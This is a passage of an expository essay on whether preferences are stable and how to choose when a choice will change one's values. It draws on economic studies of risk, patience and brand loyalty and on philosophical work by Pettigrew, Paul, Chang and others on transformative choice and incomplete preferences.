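Keeping her present worldview is worth 6. Becoming a cyclist is worth (1 − λ) × 10 + λ × 2, or 10 − 8λ, which is more than 6 if λ is below 0.5. Bernheim and colleagues call the trait that determines λ "mindset flexibility". A flexible motorist with a λ of 0.25 values the change at 8 and makes it. An inflexible one with a λ of 0.75 values it at 4 and keeps driving. If λ were 0, she would adopt whichever worldview would make her most satisfied with the life it led to. If λ were 1, she would judge everything as she does now and never change.

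People can also hold a mixture of worldviews, though this makes no difference in the example above, where the motorist either changes completely or not at all. But suppose cyclists are calmer in traffic, so that someone with their worldview would rate even driving at 7. The inflexible motorist can then adopt a little of that worldview, keep driving and enjoy it more. After that, a further step looks attractive too. Bernheim and colleagues prove that she will eventually become a complete cyclist, and that a less flexible person takes smaller steps. If people can also choose how flexible to be, a motorist who wants to keep driving for now will make herself as inflexible as possible, so that her future self changes more slowly.

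The theory implies that a temporary policy can have permanent effects. Suppose the city bans cars for some years and the inflexible motorist must hold one worldview or the other. She plans ten years ahead without discounting. If she keeps the motorist's worldview, each year of the ban is worth 2 and each year after it 6. If she adopts the cyclist's, every year is worth 4 by her weighted sum. She should change if the ban will last more than five years, and once she has changed she won't want to change back. A heavy tax on driving would have the same effect if it kept her out of the car for as long.

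These predictions depend on comparing a cyclist's 10 with a motorist's 6, so they have the same problem of units as the commuter's choice between promotion and friends. If we double the cyclist's figures, the motorist changes whenever λ is below about 0.78. The theory therefore needs numbers that measure something both worldviews share, such as happiness. Because the theory keeps λ and both columns of the table fixed, Stigler and Becker could accept it as a theory of stable tastes at a deeper level. They would find it harder to accept that a commuter's ranking of her actual options can depend on a ban that ended years ago.

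### Asking the same people twice

The simplest way to find out whether preferences are stable is to measure them twice, some time apart. Researchers usually report the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that people have kept their positions relative to one another, but their preferences may still have changed. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1.

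Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 long-running surveys in which 579,114 people had answered questions about risk or made risky choices. They estimated how much of the difference between people was more than random error, for each of three kinds of measure:

| How people's attitude to risk was measured | Reliability | Most and least reliable domains |
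|---|---|---|
| They rated their own willingness to take risks | 0.61 | Recreation 0.66, work 0.52 |
| They reported how often they did risky things | 0.60 | Smoking 0.91, ethics 0.18 |
| They chose between gambles or played risky games | 0.25 | Investment 0.33, insurance 0.21 |

The last row isn't good evidence that preferences change, though it is awkward for economists who trust what people choose over what they say. If three-quarters of the variance in people's scores is noise, two sets of scores will correlate at only 0.25 even if everyone's attitude stays the same. The figure for smoking is misleading in the opposite direction, because it makes preferences look more stable than it can show. Smokers keep smoking because they are addicted, which tells us little about whether their taste for risk is constant.

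The fall in correlations as the gap between measurements grows is better evidence of real change, especially for the two kinds of self-report. People's ratings of themselves were most stable in middle age. Reports of risky driving and unethical behaviour were less stable, and changed most in young adulthood and midlife.

Bagaïni and colleagues also found that different measures of risk-taking agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.17 overall and about 0.1 or less between different kinds of measure. Unreliable measurement explained very little of this disagreement. Someone who avoids risky gambles in a laboratory may therefore be willing to drive too fast. It may be a mistake to look for one attitude to risk that either changes or stays the same.

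Researchers usually measure patience by how much less people value a reward when they have to wait for it. Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability of delay*, combined 39 samples, including some that measured how people discount uncertain rewards. The average correlation between repeated measurements was 0.67, and it was higher for adults, for choices about money and for gaps of less than a month. Average scores hardly changed. An earlier study by Kirby and colleagues, cited in *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, found correlations of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year.

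Suppose a bank measures its customers' patience twice, each time dividing them into a more patient half and a less patient half. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.67 between the two measurements implies that about 73 in 100 customers will be in the same half both times. A correlation of 0.25 implies about 58 in 100, compared with 50 if the bank assigned customers to halves by tossing a coin.

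### Fines for late parents

Two years after Bowles wrote that he knew of no lasting effect from framing, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a twenty-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose to roughly double. When the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, parents continued to come late. Lateness showed no similar rise at the four centres that never had a fine.

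Parents came late more often when they were fined for it and did not improve when the fine was removed, so the cost of being late can't explain their behaviour. A natural explanation is that the fine turned a favour from the teachers into a service that parents could buy. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, argued more generally that economies rely on moral feelings as well as on self-interest.

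But the fine may have changed parents' beliefs rather than their values. Before it, they didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and the centre might have asked them to leave. They learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was fairly mild, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested this explanation themselves. To test it, a centre could tell half the parents in advance what the penalties were and how much trouble lateness caused the teachers. If the fine affected these parents as much as the others, new information would be a less likely explanation. Bowles's test would also require following the parents elsewhere, to see whether they had started collecting their children late from other activities, such as piano lessons.

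### Living through a crash

In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel asked whether people who have lived through bad years for the stock market take fewer financial risks. They used American surveys of household finances from 1960 to 2007. For each household, they calculated the average stock market return over the respondent's lifetime, with more weight on recent years.

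If the weights fall steadily to zero at birth, last year's return makes up one-fifteenth of a thirty-year-old's average and one-thirtieth of a sixty-year-old's. A 30 per cent fall in the market instead of a 6 per cent rise would therefore lower the younger person's average by 2.4 percentage points and the older person's by 1.2. Young and old investors face the same share prices and read the same news, so Malmendier and Nagel could compare how the gap between the two groups changed over the decades. People who had experienced lower returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own shares, and those who owned shares put less of their money into them.

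This design controls well for prices but less well for beliefs. Malmendier and Nagel found that people who had experienced low returns also expected lower returns in future. An investor with constant tastes would still buy fewer shares if he expected low returns. He might be wrong to give so much weight to his own lifetime when he could look up a century of returns, but that would be a mistake in his beliefs.

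One way to separate a change in tastes from a change in beliefs is to offer people a gamble with known odds. In *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (2018), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales asked clients of an Italian bank about the same hypothetical gamble before and after the 2008 crisis. After the crisis, clients would accept a smaller certain sum in place of the gamble, even those who had lost no money. Because the odds were known, their opinion of the stock market shouldn't have affected their answers. Other worries might have, since someone who fears losing their job has good reason to avoid further risks even if their tastes haven't changed.

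### East Germans and the state

In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln studied how living under communism affected Germans' preferences. They used a German survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 how far the state, rather than private individuals, should be responsible for the financial security of the old, the sick, the unemployed and others. East Germans favoured a larger role for the state than West Germans did, and the difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism for longest. The difference was shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take one or two generations to disappear.

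East Germans were poorer on average and had more to gain from state support, but this explained only part of the difference. Beliefs probably explain more. East Germans were more likely to think that people's fortunes depend on social conditions, and less likely to credit effort or ability. Two people who care equally about fairness can disagree about unemployment benefit if one thinks the unemployed are unlucky and the other thinks they are lazy. Researchers could test this by giving East and West Germans the same evidence about why people lose their jobs and seeing how much of the difference remains.

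The comparison between the two populations is also not a clean experiment, because the regions already differed before the war. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (2020), Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that what became East Germany had a larger working class and more left-wing voters. About a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were unlikely to be strong supporters of communism. Some of the difference may therefore come from who lived in the East rather than from the effect of living there. But the make-up of the population doesn't easily explain why the gap narrowed so soon after reunification.

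### What migrants buy

Tastes in groceries matter less than views about the state, but other influences on them are easier to hold constant. The most popular brand of coffee or mayonnaise often differs from one part of the United States to another. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow used the purchases of about 38,000 American households to compare people who had moved to an area with neighbours who had always lived there.

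About 60 per cent of the difference in purchases between the old home and the new one disappeared as soon as people moved. The other 40 per cent faded slowly, and half of it remained after twenty years. For example, if a brand has 60 per cent of the market where someone grew up and 20 per cent where she lives now, it makes up about 36 per cent of her purchases when she arrives and about 28 per cent twenty years later.

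The immediate change shows how much local prices, advertising and shelf space matter. They can't explain the remaining difference between the migrant and her neighbours, because they all use the same shops. She probably isn't just avoiding the trouble of comparing brands, either. Stigler and Becker's shopper looks around again when the likely gain outweighs the money and effort involved, and trying another jar of mayonnaise takes little of either.

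A migrant may still believe that her old brand is better. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), by Bronnenberg, Dubé, Gentzkow and Shapiro, found that American shoppers chose a national brand of headache remedy over the shop's own version 26 per cent of the time. Pharmacists, who know that the active ingredient is the same, did so only 9 per cent of the time. Knowledge matters less for mayonnaise, because the recipes differ. A blind tasting would help to explain the migrant's choice. If she picks out her childhood brand, she likes the taste, but if she can't tell the difference, she may be loyal to the name.

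### Rich and poor pupils in Delhi

Gautam Rao came closest to separating tastes from beliefs and prices in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (2019). In 2007, many private schools in Delhi had to start reserving a fifth of their places for poor children, who paid no fees. The policy applied to new entrants, so rich pupils had poor classmates only in the younger years. Schools also adopted it at different times, which let Rao separate the policy's effects from those of age.

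He gave pupils some money and let them share it with a child at another school. Those with poor classmates gave about 12 percentage points more of it to poor children. They also gave more to rich children, which is difficult to explain by what they had learned about poverty, since they already knew plenty of rich children.

Rao also organised a relay race. Pupils watched others run and then chose a partner, knowing they would have to spend time with that partner afterwards. Some had to choose between a faster poor child and a slower rich one. When the prize was 50 rupees, about a third chose the slower rich child, but when it was 500 rupees only about 6 per cent did. Having poor classmates reduced this discrimination by about 12 percentage points.

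The race controls for beliefs about speed, because every pupil had seen the runners. It also measures the effect of price, since pupils discriminated less when it cost them more. Any remaining difference between pupils facing the same prize must come from something else. A boy who has sat next to poor children for years may discriminate less because he knows they are good company and expects to enjoy the time with them afterwards, but that can't explain why he also gives more money to children he will never meet.

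### Preferences during the pandemic

Goossens and Knoef (2025), in *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, looked for changes over days rather than the years that Rao's pupils had spent together. During 2020 they measured 2,266 people's attitudes to risk and delay by asking them to divide money between an earlier and a later date at different rates of return. Both patience and aversion to risk moved with the daily change in the number of people in hospital with COVID-19. Averages over whole rounds of the survey looked stable, so comparing only those would have missed the movement.

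These people had no influence over national hospital figures, so their preferences are unlikely to have caused the figures to change. But worse figures could make someone less sure of next month's income, or of being well enough to enjoy money later. Either doubt would be a reason to take the money sooner, even if the person's tastes hadn't changed. Researchers could follow up by asking people about their income and health on the same days and checking whether the effect remained among those whose answers hadn't changed.

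In *Persistence of individual and social preferences in rural settings*, Castillo and Hernandez followed 1,262 farming households through four surveys between 2019 and 2022. The households' willingness to take risks shifted for about two years and then returned to its earlier level. This suggests that they were responding to circumstances that later improved, and that the pandemic had not permanently changed their tastes.

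A more direct approach is to give people different opportunities at random, as *Searching for Preference Stability in a State Dependent World* (2017) did to test Stigler and Becker's view. People's attitudes to risk and competition were consistent with stable preferences that respond to present circumstances, but their confidence seemed to depend on their past experiences. If only present circumstances matter, people with different pasts should behave alike once they have the same options and information, yet Bronnenberg's migrants bought different brands from their neighbours even though they had the same shops.

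### When constancy is a good approximation

It is reasonable to treat adults' patience in choices about money as constant over a few weeks or months, and probably over a year if nothing dramatic happens. The assumption is safer for averages than for individuals. Changes in individual patience that offset each other don't matter to an economist forecasting total savings, but they should concern a bank that recommends investments based on one questionnaire. Such a bank would also do better to ask customers about their attitude to risk than to infer it from a single game.

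Applying a measurement from one part of life to another is also risky. *Measuring time and risk preferences* found that people's results on two choice tasks were very stable and matched their financial decisions, but had little connection with most of their other important decisions. An insurer could use such results to predict who will buy more cover, but not who will smoke.

Assuming that preferences are constant works less well for young adults, whose driving and other risky habits change quickly, and for anyone in the middle of a crisis. Their choices between the same options may change even when their underlying tastes don't, and a forecaster who relies on measurements from the year before will be wrong whether their tastes have changed or only their choices. The assumption works worst for policies that change whom people grow up with or what they regard as a favour, because the change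 in behaviour can outlast the policy, as it did in Haifa.

Brand preferences are the best case for treating tastes as fixed, because they change slowly. The migrant's old brand makes up 36 per cent of her purchases when she arrives, compared with about 20 per cent of her neighbours'. If that gap halves every twenty years, it closes by about 3.4 per cent a year. A shop that treats her tastes as fixed will therefore overestimate the brand's share of her purchases by about half a percentage point after a year. A manufacturer that does the same when deciding where to build a factory will be out by eight points after the factory's twenty-year life.

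## Choosing when the choice will change your values

People can sometimes foresee that a choice will change their values. Pettigrew imagines Aneri, who has been offered a place to train as a police officer and a job as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than deciding things for herself. The conservation job would suit her now, because it mostly involves following committees' protocols but leaves her some freedom. Police work would leave her very little, and with her current values she would find it frustrating. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their work. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and she will then like her job slightly better than she would have liked conservation.

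Suppose we can put numbers on this:

| | Judged by her present values | Judged by the values she would have in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation work | 8 | 8 |
| Police work | 3 | 9 |

Aneri should clearly choose conservation if she goes by her present values, but she should join the police if she judges each job by the values she would have while doing it. The commuter who wondered whether to put her friends first was asking which values to have. Aneri only wants to choose a job, but the values she ends up with will depend on which one she takes.

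### Big decisions

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for objects of ordinary size but not for atoms or galaxies. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) illustrates her view with a trip to the supermarket. Planning the week's meals is a medium-sized decision, and decision theory suits it well. Taking one of several identical boxes of cornflakes is a small decision. The shopper has nothing to weigh up, so she just "picks" one. A big decision changes the beliefs and desires a person uses to make other decisions, and it is hard to reverse. Ullmann-Margalit said that people "opt" in these cases, and she thought that nobody could do so rationally, because any calculation would rely on the outlook that was about to change.

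One of her examples is a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He hadn't wanted to become someone content with that kind of life, but afterwards he approved of having changed. Because his second-order preferences changed along with his other preferences, they can't settle whether he chose well. We could ask which second-order preferences he ought to have had, but Pettigrew warns that this may only start a regress.

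Ullmann-Margalit believed that people could still opt reasonably, for instance by taking small steps. A couple can live together before they marry. Aneri could volunteer with the police at weekends and find out how she likes it while she can still turn back. This is sensible advice, but the trial could make her a different sort of person without her ever having decided to become one. If six months of weekends make her more conformist, she will then judge police work with values that it has helped to form.

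Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, doubts that such cases defeat decision theory. A person can always choose by her present preferences, once she has taken into account what she expects to prefer later. Suppose someone who is wary of having a child learns from parents who were once equally wary that most of them are delighted. She may become more willing to take the risk. Aneri might similarly raise her present score for police work when she realises that she would come to enjoy it. But she might know this and still score it at 3, because she doesn't want to become someone who enjoys it. She would then turn down a career that would have made her content for decades, and we may wonder whether her present outlook should count for so much.

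### Judging a life by how it feels to lead it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that she will wish she were single if she marries, and wish she were married if she stays single. She can't follow the preferences she will have later, because they will favour whichever option she turned down. Bykvist's solution is to compare only how she would feel about each life while living it. Suppose that if she married she would rate marriage 6 and single life 8, and if she stayed single she would rate single life 4 and marriage 9. Bykvist would compare the 6 with the 4 and advise her to marry, even though she would then prefer to be single.

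For Aneri, this method compares 9 with 8 and favours the police. It would do so even if police work now horrified her, because her present opinion of that life doesn't count. The theory that her underlying utility never changes has the same result. Pettigrew complains that that theory makes it too easy to give up one's values, and his complaint seems to apply here too. Bykvist can partly answer it, because he asks only what would be prudent. Aneri might accept that joining the police would be better for her but still refuse because she thinks conformity is bad for other people.

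In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist also argues that measuring how well a life is going by the person's own attitudes risks incoherence if preferences determine what is better for us and desires determine what is good for us. Suppose a woman would want to be married if she were married, but would want to be single even more. If she were single, she would dislike it, but would dislike marriage more. She would prefer to be single either way, so single life is better for her. But single life would be bad for her, because she would dislike it, and marriage would be good for her, because she would want it. Single life would then be better for her than marriage, even though single life would be bad for her and marriage would be good.

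### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group. Its members are her "selves", meaning the person as she is at different times with the values she has at those times. As Pettigrew put it in a 2021 essay, the present self holds the power to decide for the group and will pass it on to the next. She should use her own present beliefs, because they already reflect whatever evidence she has about what she used to believe or will come to believe. The members of a group can't complain if whoever is in charge uses the best available estimate of the facts. They could complain if she considered only her own wishes. Pettigrew therefore combines the utilities of the different selves:

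Utility of an outcome = w₁ × utility to her past self + w₂ × utility to her present self + w₃ × utility to her future self

The weights add up to 1. If she isn't sure what an option will lead to, she averages the totals for its possible outcomes, using her present probabilities.

Suppose Aneri gives her past self no weight and her present self a weight of w, which leaves 1 − w for her future self:

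Conservation: 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8

Police: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

Police work scores higher than conservation only if w, the weight she gives her present self, is less than 1/6. If she gives both selves equal weight, police work scores 6 and she should choose conservation. If she gives her present self a tenth of the weight, police work scores 8.4 and she should join the police.

This result is sensitive to the scores. In Pettigrew's own version of the case, conservation scores 5 and police work scores 3 now and 10 later, so police work wins whenever w is below 5/7. It is also sensitive to how sure Aneri is that her values will adapt. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they won't, and that she will go on scoring police work at 3. Its expected score is then:

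0.8 × (9 − 6w) + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8 − 4.8w

This is below 8 even if w is zero. She should choose conservation however little weight she gives to her present self.

The speed of the change matters too. Suppose Aneri gives equal weight to every year of a forty-year career. If her values adapt after one year, she scores police work at 3 for only that year, and it comes out ahead with an average of 8.85. If they take ten years to adapt, the average is 7.5 and she should choose conservation.

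Bernheim and colleagues used a similar formula, discussed earlier, to predict when a motorist would adopt a cyclist's outlook. Their λ plays the same role as Aneri's w, but it describes how flexible a person is. Pettigrew wants to advise people, so he needs to say what the weight should be.

### Putting two selves on one scale

He also has to explain how Aneri can compare the 9 with the 8. Since utilities have no fixed zero or unit, we could subtract 2 from every score her future police self would give without changing what the scores represent. Police work would then score 3 now and 7 later, and conservation would have the higher total however she weighted her present and future scores.

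One possible rule is to give everyone's worst outcome a 0 and everyone's best outcome a 100. Pettigrew objects that people could then change how much they value something just by using their imagination. Suppose Michael scores a lemon ice cream at 60, and then thinks of a torture that would score -100 on the same scale. The torture becomes the new 0, so his previous worst outcome moves up to 50 and the ice cream moves up to 80, even though he doesn't value ice cream any more than he did before.

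Another approach is to look for something that Aneri will value equally in either job. She probably prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and joining the police is unlikely to change how much. If we give that difference the same size on both scales, they will share a unit but not a zero. This wouldn't matter for an ordinary committee, because adding 2 to all of one member's scores raises every option equally. But each of Aneri's jobs leads to a different future self, so adding 2 to all the future police officer's scores raises the total for police work but not the total for conservation.

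Pettigrew himself proposes comparing changes in how much Aneri values something with differences among her present values. Suppose she now scores police work at 3 and a third job at 9. She might judge that police work will rise in her estimation by exactly as much as she now prefers the third job to it. The rise is then 6, and her future score for police work is 9. Together with a similar judgement about another outcome, this fixes the zero and the unit of her future scale.

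An experienced officer might make these judgements by remembering how she used to feel. Aneri has to make them beforehand, so she may need to ask officers who once had values like hers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that such comparisons are meaningful. Research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests that the comparisons are at least difficult. Rough comparisons might be good enough if police work scored 3 now and 50 later. With a future score of 9, Aneri has little room for error, because police work can't win at any weight if the true score is below 8.

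### Can she know what she will value?

Paul has a more basic objection to calculations like Aneri's. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she distinguished two ways an experience can change someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches her what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way, as a first taste of Vegemite might. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or her aims in life. Paul's main example is having a child, which she thinks does both. A woman who wants to calculate whether to become a parent needs a utility for being one. Paul argues that this depends on what parenthood would be like for her, which she can't know before she decides.

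Some of Paul's critics reply that people can know more than she allows. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Others think that we can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that delights everyone who looks inside, although nobody can describe the experience, and argue that it would be rational to look.

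Chang adds that how an experience feels is seldom the main thing at stake. In 1999 Mike May had an operation that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. He couldn't know beforehand what seeing would be like, but he could have known that it might make him less dependent on other people and bring him closer to his family. Chang thinks such considerations usually allow a rough estimate of an option's value. The estimate may be too rough to decide a close case. For example, someone can know that parenthood is better than being skinned alive, a comparison Chang uses, and still not know whether to have a child.

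Pettigrew answers Paul by treating a person's future utility as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose a man is wondering whether to adopt, and he learns that 30 per cent of parents score parenthood at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 10. If he has no reason to think himself unusual, the expected utility of adopting is:

0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

If he scores remaining childless at 0, he should not adopt. He can work this out without knowing what parenthood is like.

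Paul replies that such a choice would not be authentic, because the man would be letting statistics about other people decide what kind of person he becomes. Pettigrew thinks the man is using the statistics as evidence of what he himself would value. Pettigrew distinguishes this from giving up one's own judgement, as someone does who adopts society's moral opinions because he lacks the courage to follow his own. This seems a fair answer, since people often learn about themselves from others, and a patient who asks how others coped with an operation is still making her own decision.

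Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. The man can answer this question because it is about his present preferences. But curiosity is a strange reason to adopt a child, who has interests of his own. It also gives little help in choosing between parenthood and a monastery, because either would be a discovery. *Choosing to be changed* objects that a person who relies only on curiosity overlooks moral reasons and the role her existing identity should play in a major decision.

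The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks the problem with the man's calculation is that he doesn't know the probabilities. She holds that a degree of confidence can count as knowledge, but only if the person can rule out relevant alternatives. His figures describe all parents, but he would be an adoptive parent with a supportive family. Among parents like that, the proportions might be 10 per cent at −12, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at 10. The expected utility of adopting would then be 3.6, and he should go ahead. Moss says that if he can't rule this out, his original figures can't give him a reason to choose either way.

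Decision theorists disagree about what he may do instead, because his probabilities are not precise. Some would permit any option that is best by at least one set of probabilities he can't rule out, so he could either adopt or not. Others permit only an option that is best by every such set, so neither choice would be permissible.

Moss is right that averages can mislead people who differ from the average, but this problem is not specific to choices that change a person's values. A patient who relies on overall survival rates when considering routine surgery faces it too. The man also has to do something, and if he has looked for figures about people like himself and found none, he seems to have no better guide than his best estimate.

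### Fernando, Fernanda and the weights

Even if Aneri knew every score exactly, she would still have to choose the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this is where she most needs help and that Pettigrew's theory gives her little. Burri discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10 per cent of his payments to effective charities after he retires. He can't reverse the decision once he has made it. He would like to sign up now, but he expects that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Suppose his scores are:

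| | Present self | Retired self |
|---|---|---|
| Give to charity | 10 | 4 |
| Commission portraits | 2 | 9 |

If his present self has a weight of w, charity scores 4 + 6w and portraits score 9 − 7w. He should sign up if w is more than 5/13, or about 0.38. Pettigrew's theory of rational choice doesn't determine whether w is that high.

Pettigrew accepts this, but thinks some weights are more reasonable than others. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically close to the present one, for example in their memories and values. This protects people from abandoning their values whenever other values would be easier to satisfy. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears he will then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if this happens, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. The young socialist would presumably give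 that rich older man very little weight.

Pettigrew argues that past selves can also have a claim on a person who now benefits from their sacrifices. Another of his characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join their band and a university offers her a place. If she can study physics only because of money she once saved for a recording studio, her old ambition might deserve some weight.

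The test of psychological closeness implies that Fernando should favour his present self and sign up. Burri then introduces Fernanda, whose scores are the reverse of Fernando's. She wants portraits now but expects to want to give to charity when she retires. She would spend her money on portraits if she used the weights that lead Fernando to give his to charity. Burri suggests that Fernanda could reasonably give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this, since it lets people set the weights for any reason they find persuasive. But then their moral opinion, rather than the formula, decides the matter.

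The objection is less serious when the weights don't change the choice. If Aneri is only 80 per cent sure that her values will adapt, she should choose conservation at any weight, and she might not have seen this without the calculation. Two friends who disagree about Fernando can also use the formula to find out whether they disagree about how much he will enjoy the portraits or about how much his retirement should count now. Burri recommends the book despite her criticism because she believes no work in decision theory could do much better.

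### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often settle these questions by imagining themselves looking back. Pettigrew shows how this can go wrong in the case of Deborah, who has decided to have a baby and must choose whether to conceive now or wait three months. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer around the age of forty. In three months the virus will be gone. At present she would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had had a different one, so she could tell herself that she will be glad she didn't wait.

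This is probably true, but she would also be glad if she did wait, because she would love that child just as much. Pettigrew's character Cheragh has the opposite problem. She is wondering whether to write a novel, and knows that writing it would raise her literary standards. If she writes it, the book will fall short of her new standards and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her old standards and wish she had written it. If people should do whatever they will be glad to have done, Deborah should both wait and not wait, and Cheragh should neither write the novel nor leave it unwritten.

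Expecting to be glad of a choice is sometimes a good reason to make it. Former sceptics may tell a man who dreads taking up running that they now sleep better and are glad they started. Their gladness is evidence that running would bring him a benefit he already wants, better sleep. Deborah's future gladness would be evidence only that parents become attached to their children. She already knew that, and it is equally true of the child she would have if she waited.

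Suppose she uses the weighted sum. Waiting scores 10 by both her present values and her later ones. Conceiving now scores 2 by her present values and 10 by the values she would have afterwards, so she should wait if her present self has any weight. But if caring for a child in danger made the bond even stronger, raising the later score to 12, conceiving now would score 12 − 10w in total, and she should do it if w were below 1/5.

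Most people would think this the wrong answer at any weight, because of what would happen to the child. Yet it is hard to say that Deborah would harm her child by conceiving now, since that child would not otherwise exist. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Her present score of 2 may well reflect her concern about having a child with such a prospect, but the calculation counts that concern only as her present preference, which her later love for the child can outweigh. If the concern is a moral reason to wait, it should not weaken because she will feel differently afterwards.

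### Growing into new values

The philosopher Agnes Callard argued in 2018 that people often work their way towards new values, a process she calls aspiration. All these calculations leave that process out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur begins with only a vague idea of what there is to appreciate. She can't yet choose a wine for its qualities, but she has what Callard calls a proleptic reason to taste it carefully, meaning a provisional reason that points towards a value she doesn't fully grasp. Callard thinks becoming a parent is often like this too. Many people spend years thinking about children and learning what raising them involves before they make what may look like a sudden decision.

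A decision theorist could say that the beginner already prefers becoming a connoisseur to remaining ignorant, and give that preference a number. The classes are then a means to an end she has now. This fits her choice to enrol, but it doesn't fully describe her attitude. If she finds a famous wine dull, she suspects that she is missing something and tries again, treating the low utility she currently assigns it as a mistake to correct.

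Pettigrew's formula comes closer, because it lets her give a large weight to the connoisseur she hopes to become. But suppose a pill would give her the same love of wine overnight. If the burdens and the later pleasures were equal, the weighted sum would be the same for the pill and the classes. Someone who aspires to understand wine might well refuse the pill, because she wants to love wine for reasons she has come to see. The model would fit her choice if we gave the two outcomes different scores, but those scores would depend on a judgement about which ways of acquiring values are good, and the model doesn't supply that judgement.

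Aneri's change in values would be more like the one from the pill. She expects the job to make her more conformist, but she doesn't already admire conformity and hope to appreciate it better. On Callard's account, a woman who had always respected police discipline and wanted to acquire it would have a reason to join that Aneri lacks, even if her score for every outcome matched Aneri's.

Chang thinks a person can also change her values just by choosing. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to work as a volunteer doctor in a war zone may become a different sort of person as soon as she commits herself, before she has treated any patients. In Chang's view, such a commitment can create a new reason. But it can settle a question only when the person's "given" reasons, which don't depend on her will, fail to settle it. If a toy would be bad for a child, her parents can't make it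 right to buy it by committing themselves to granting her every wish.

Our given reasons can fail to settle a choice when two options are "on a par", which means we can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Suppose this is true of Aneri's two jobs. She commits herself to the police, and her commitment gives her an additional reason to join, which makes joining the right choice for her. She could equally have committed herself to conservation, and that would then have been the right choice.

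Philosophers disagree about whether the will can create reasons. A sceptic might say that Aneri has only picked a career, as a shopper picks a box of cornflakes. Chang could reply that the shopper has no reason to stay loyal to her box, whereas Aneri's commitment gives her a reason to persevere through a dull first year. But someone who tossed a coin and stubbornly stuck to the result would behave the same way, so an economist who looked only at choices couldn't tell Aneri from the coin-tosser.

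Before Aneri commits to the police, decision theorists can describe her by a set of utility functions, some of which rank the police higher and some of which rank conservation higher. After she commits, they can use just the ones that rank the police higher. They can't derive the second description from the first by maximising utility, because the original functions don't all rank the same job higher. They could add some utility for the satisfaction of being committed to something, but she would get that from either job.

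## Whether rationality requires one complete and unchanging ranking

Aneri's two jobs, if they are on a par, are a good test of whether a rational person must be able to rank everything. Suppose the council adds a £100 joining bonus to the conservation job. If she had been exactly indifferent between the jobs, she would now prefer conservation, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. But few people would choose a career for £100. Aneri prefers the conservation job with the bonus to the same job without it, and she still can't rank either version against the police job.

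Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If someone is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one makes her prefer it, whereas if she has a "preferential gap", some improvements leave her undecided. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Thornley (2023) imagines someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when a dollar bill is added to the egg. No single utility function can represent such a person's preferences. If both of Aneri's jobs scored 8, conservation with the bonus would have to score more than 8, so she would have to prefer it to the police job.

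Aneri has a gap in her preferences because she has compared the two jobs and still has no ranking. She wouldn't have a gap merely because she hadn't compared them yet. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, compares preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but can work out any sum when asked.

Her choice may hide this, since she has to take one job or the other and an observer may record that as a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the same problem in the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. The people who supply the data generally have to pick one of two alternatives and can't say that the two are incomparable.

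### Plural values and "Rational Fools"

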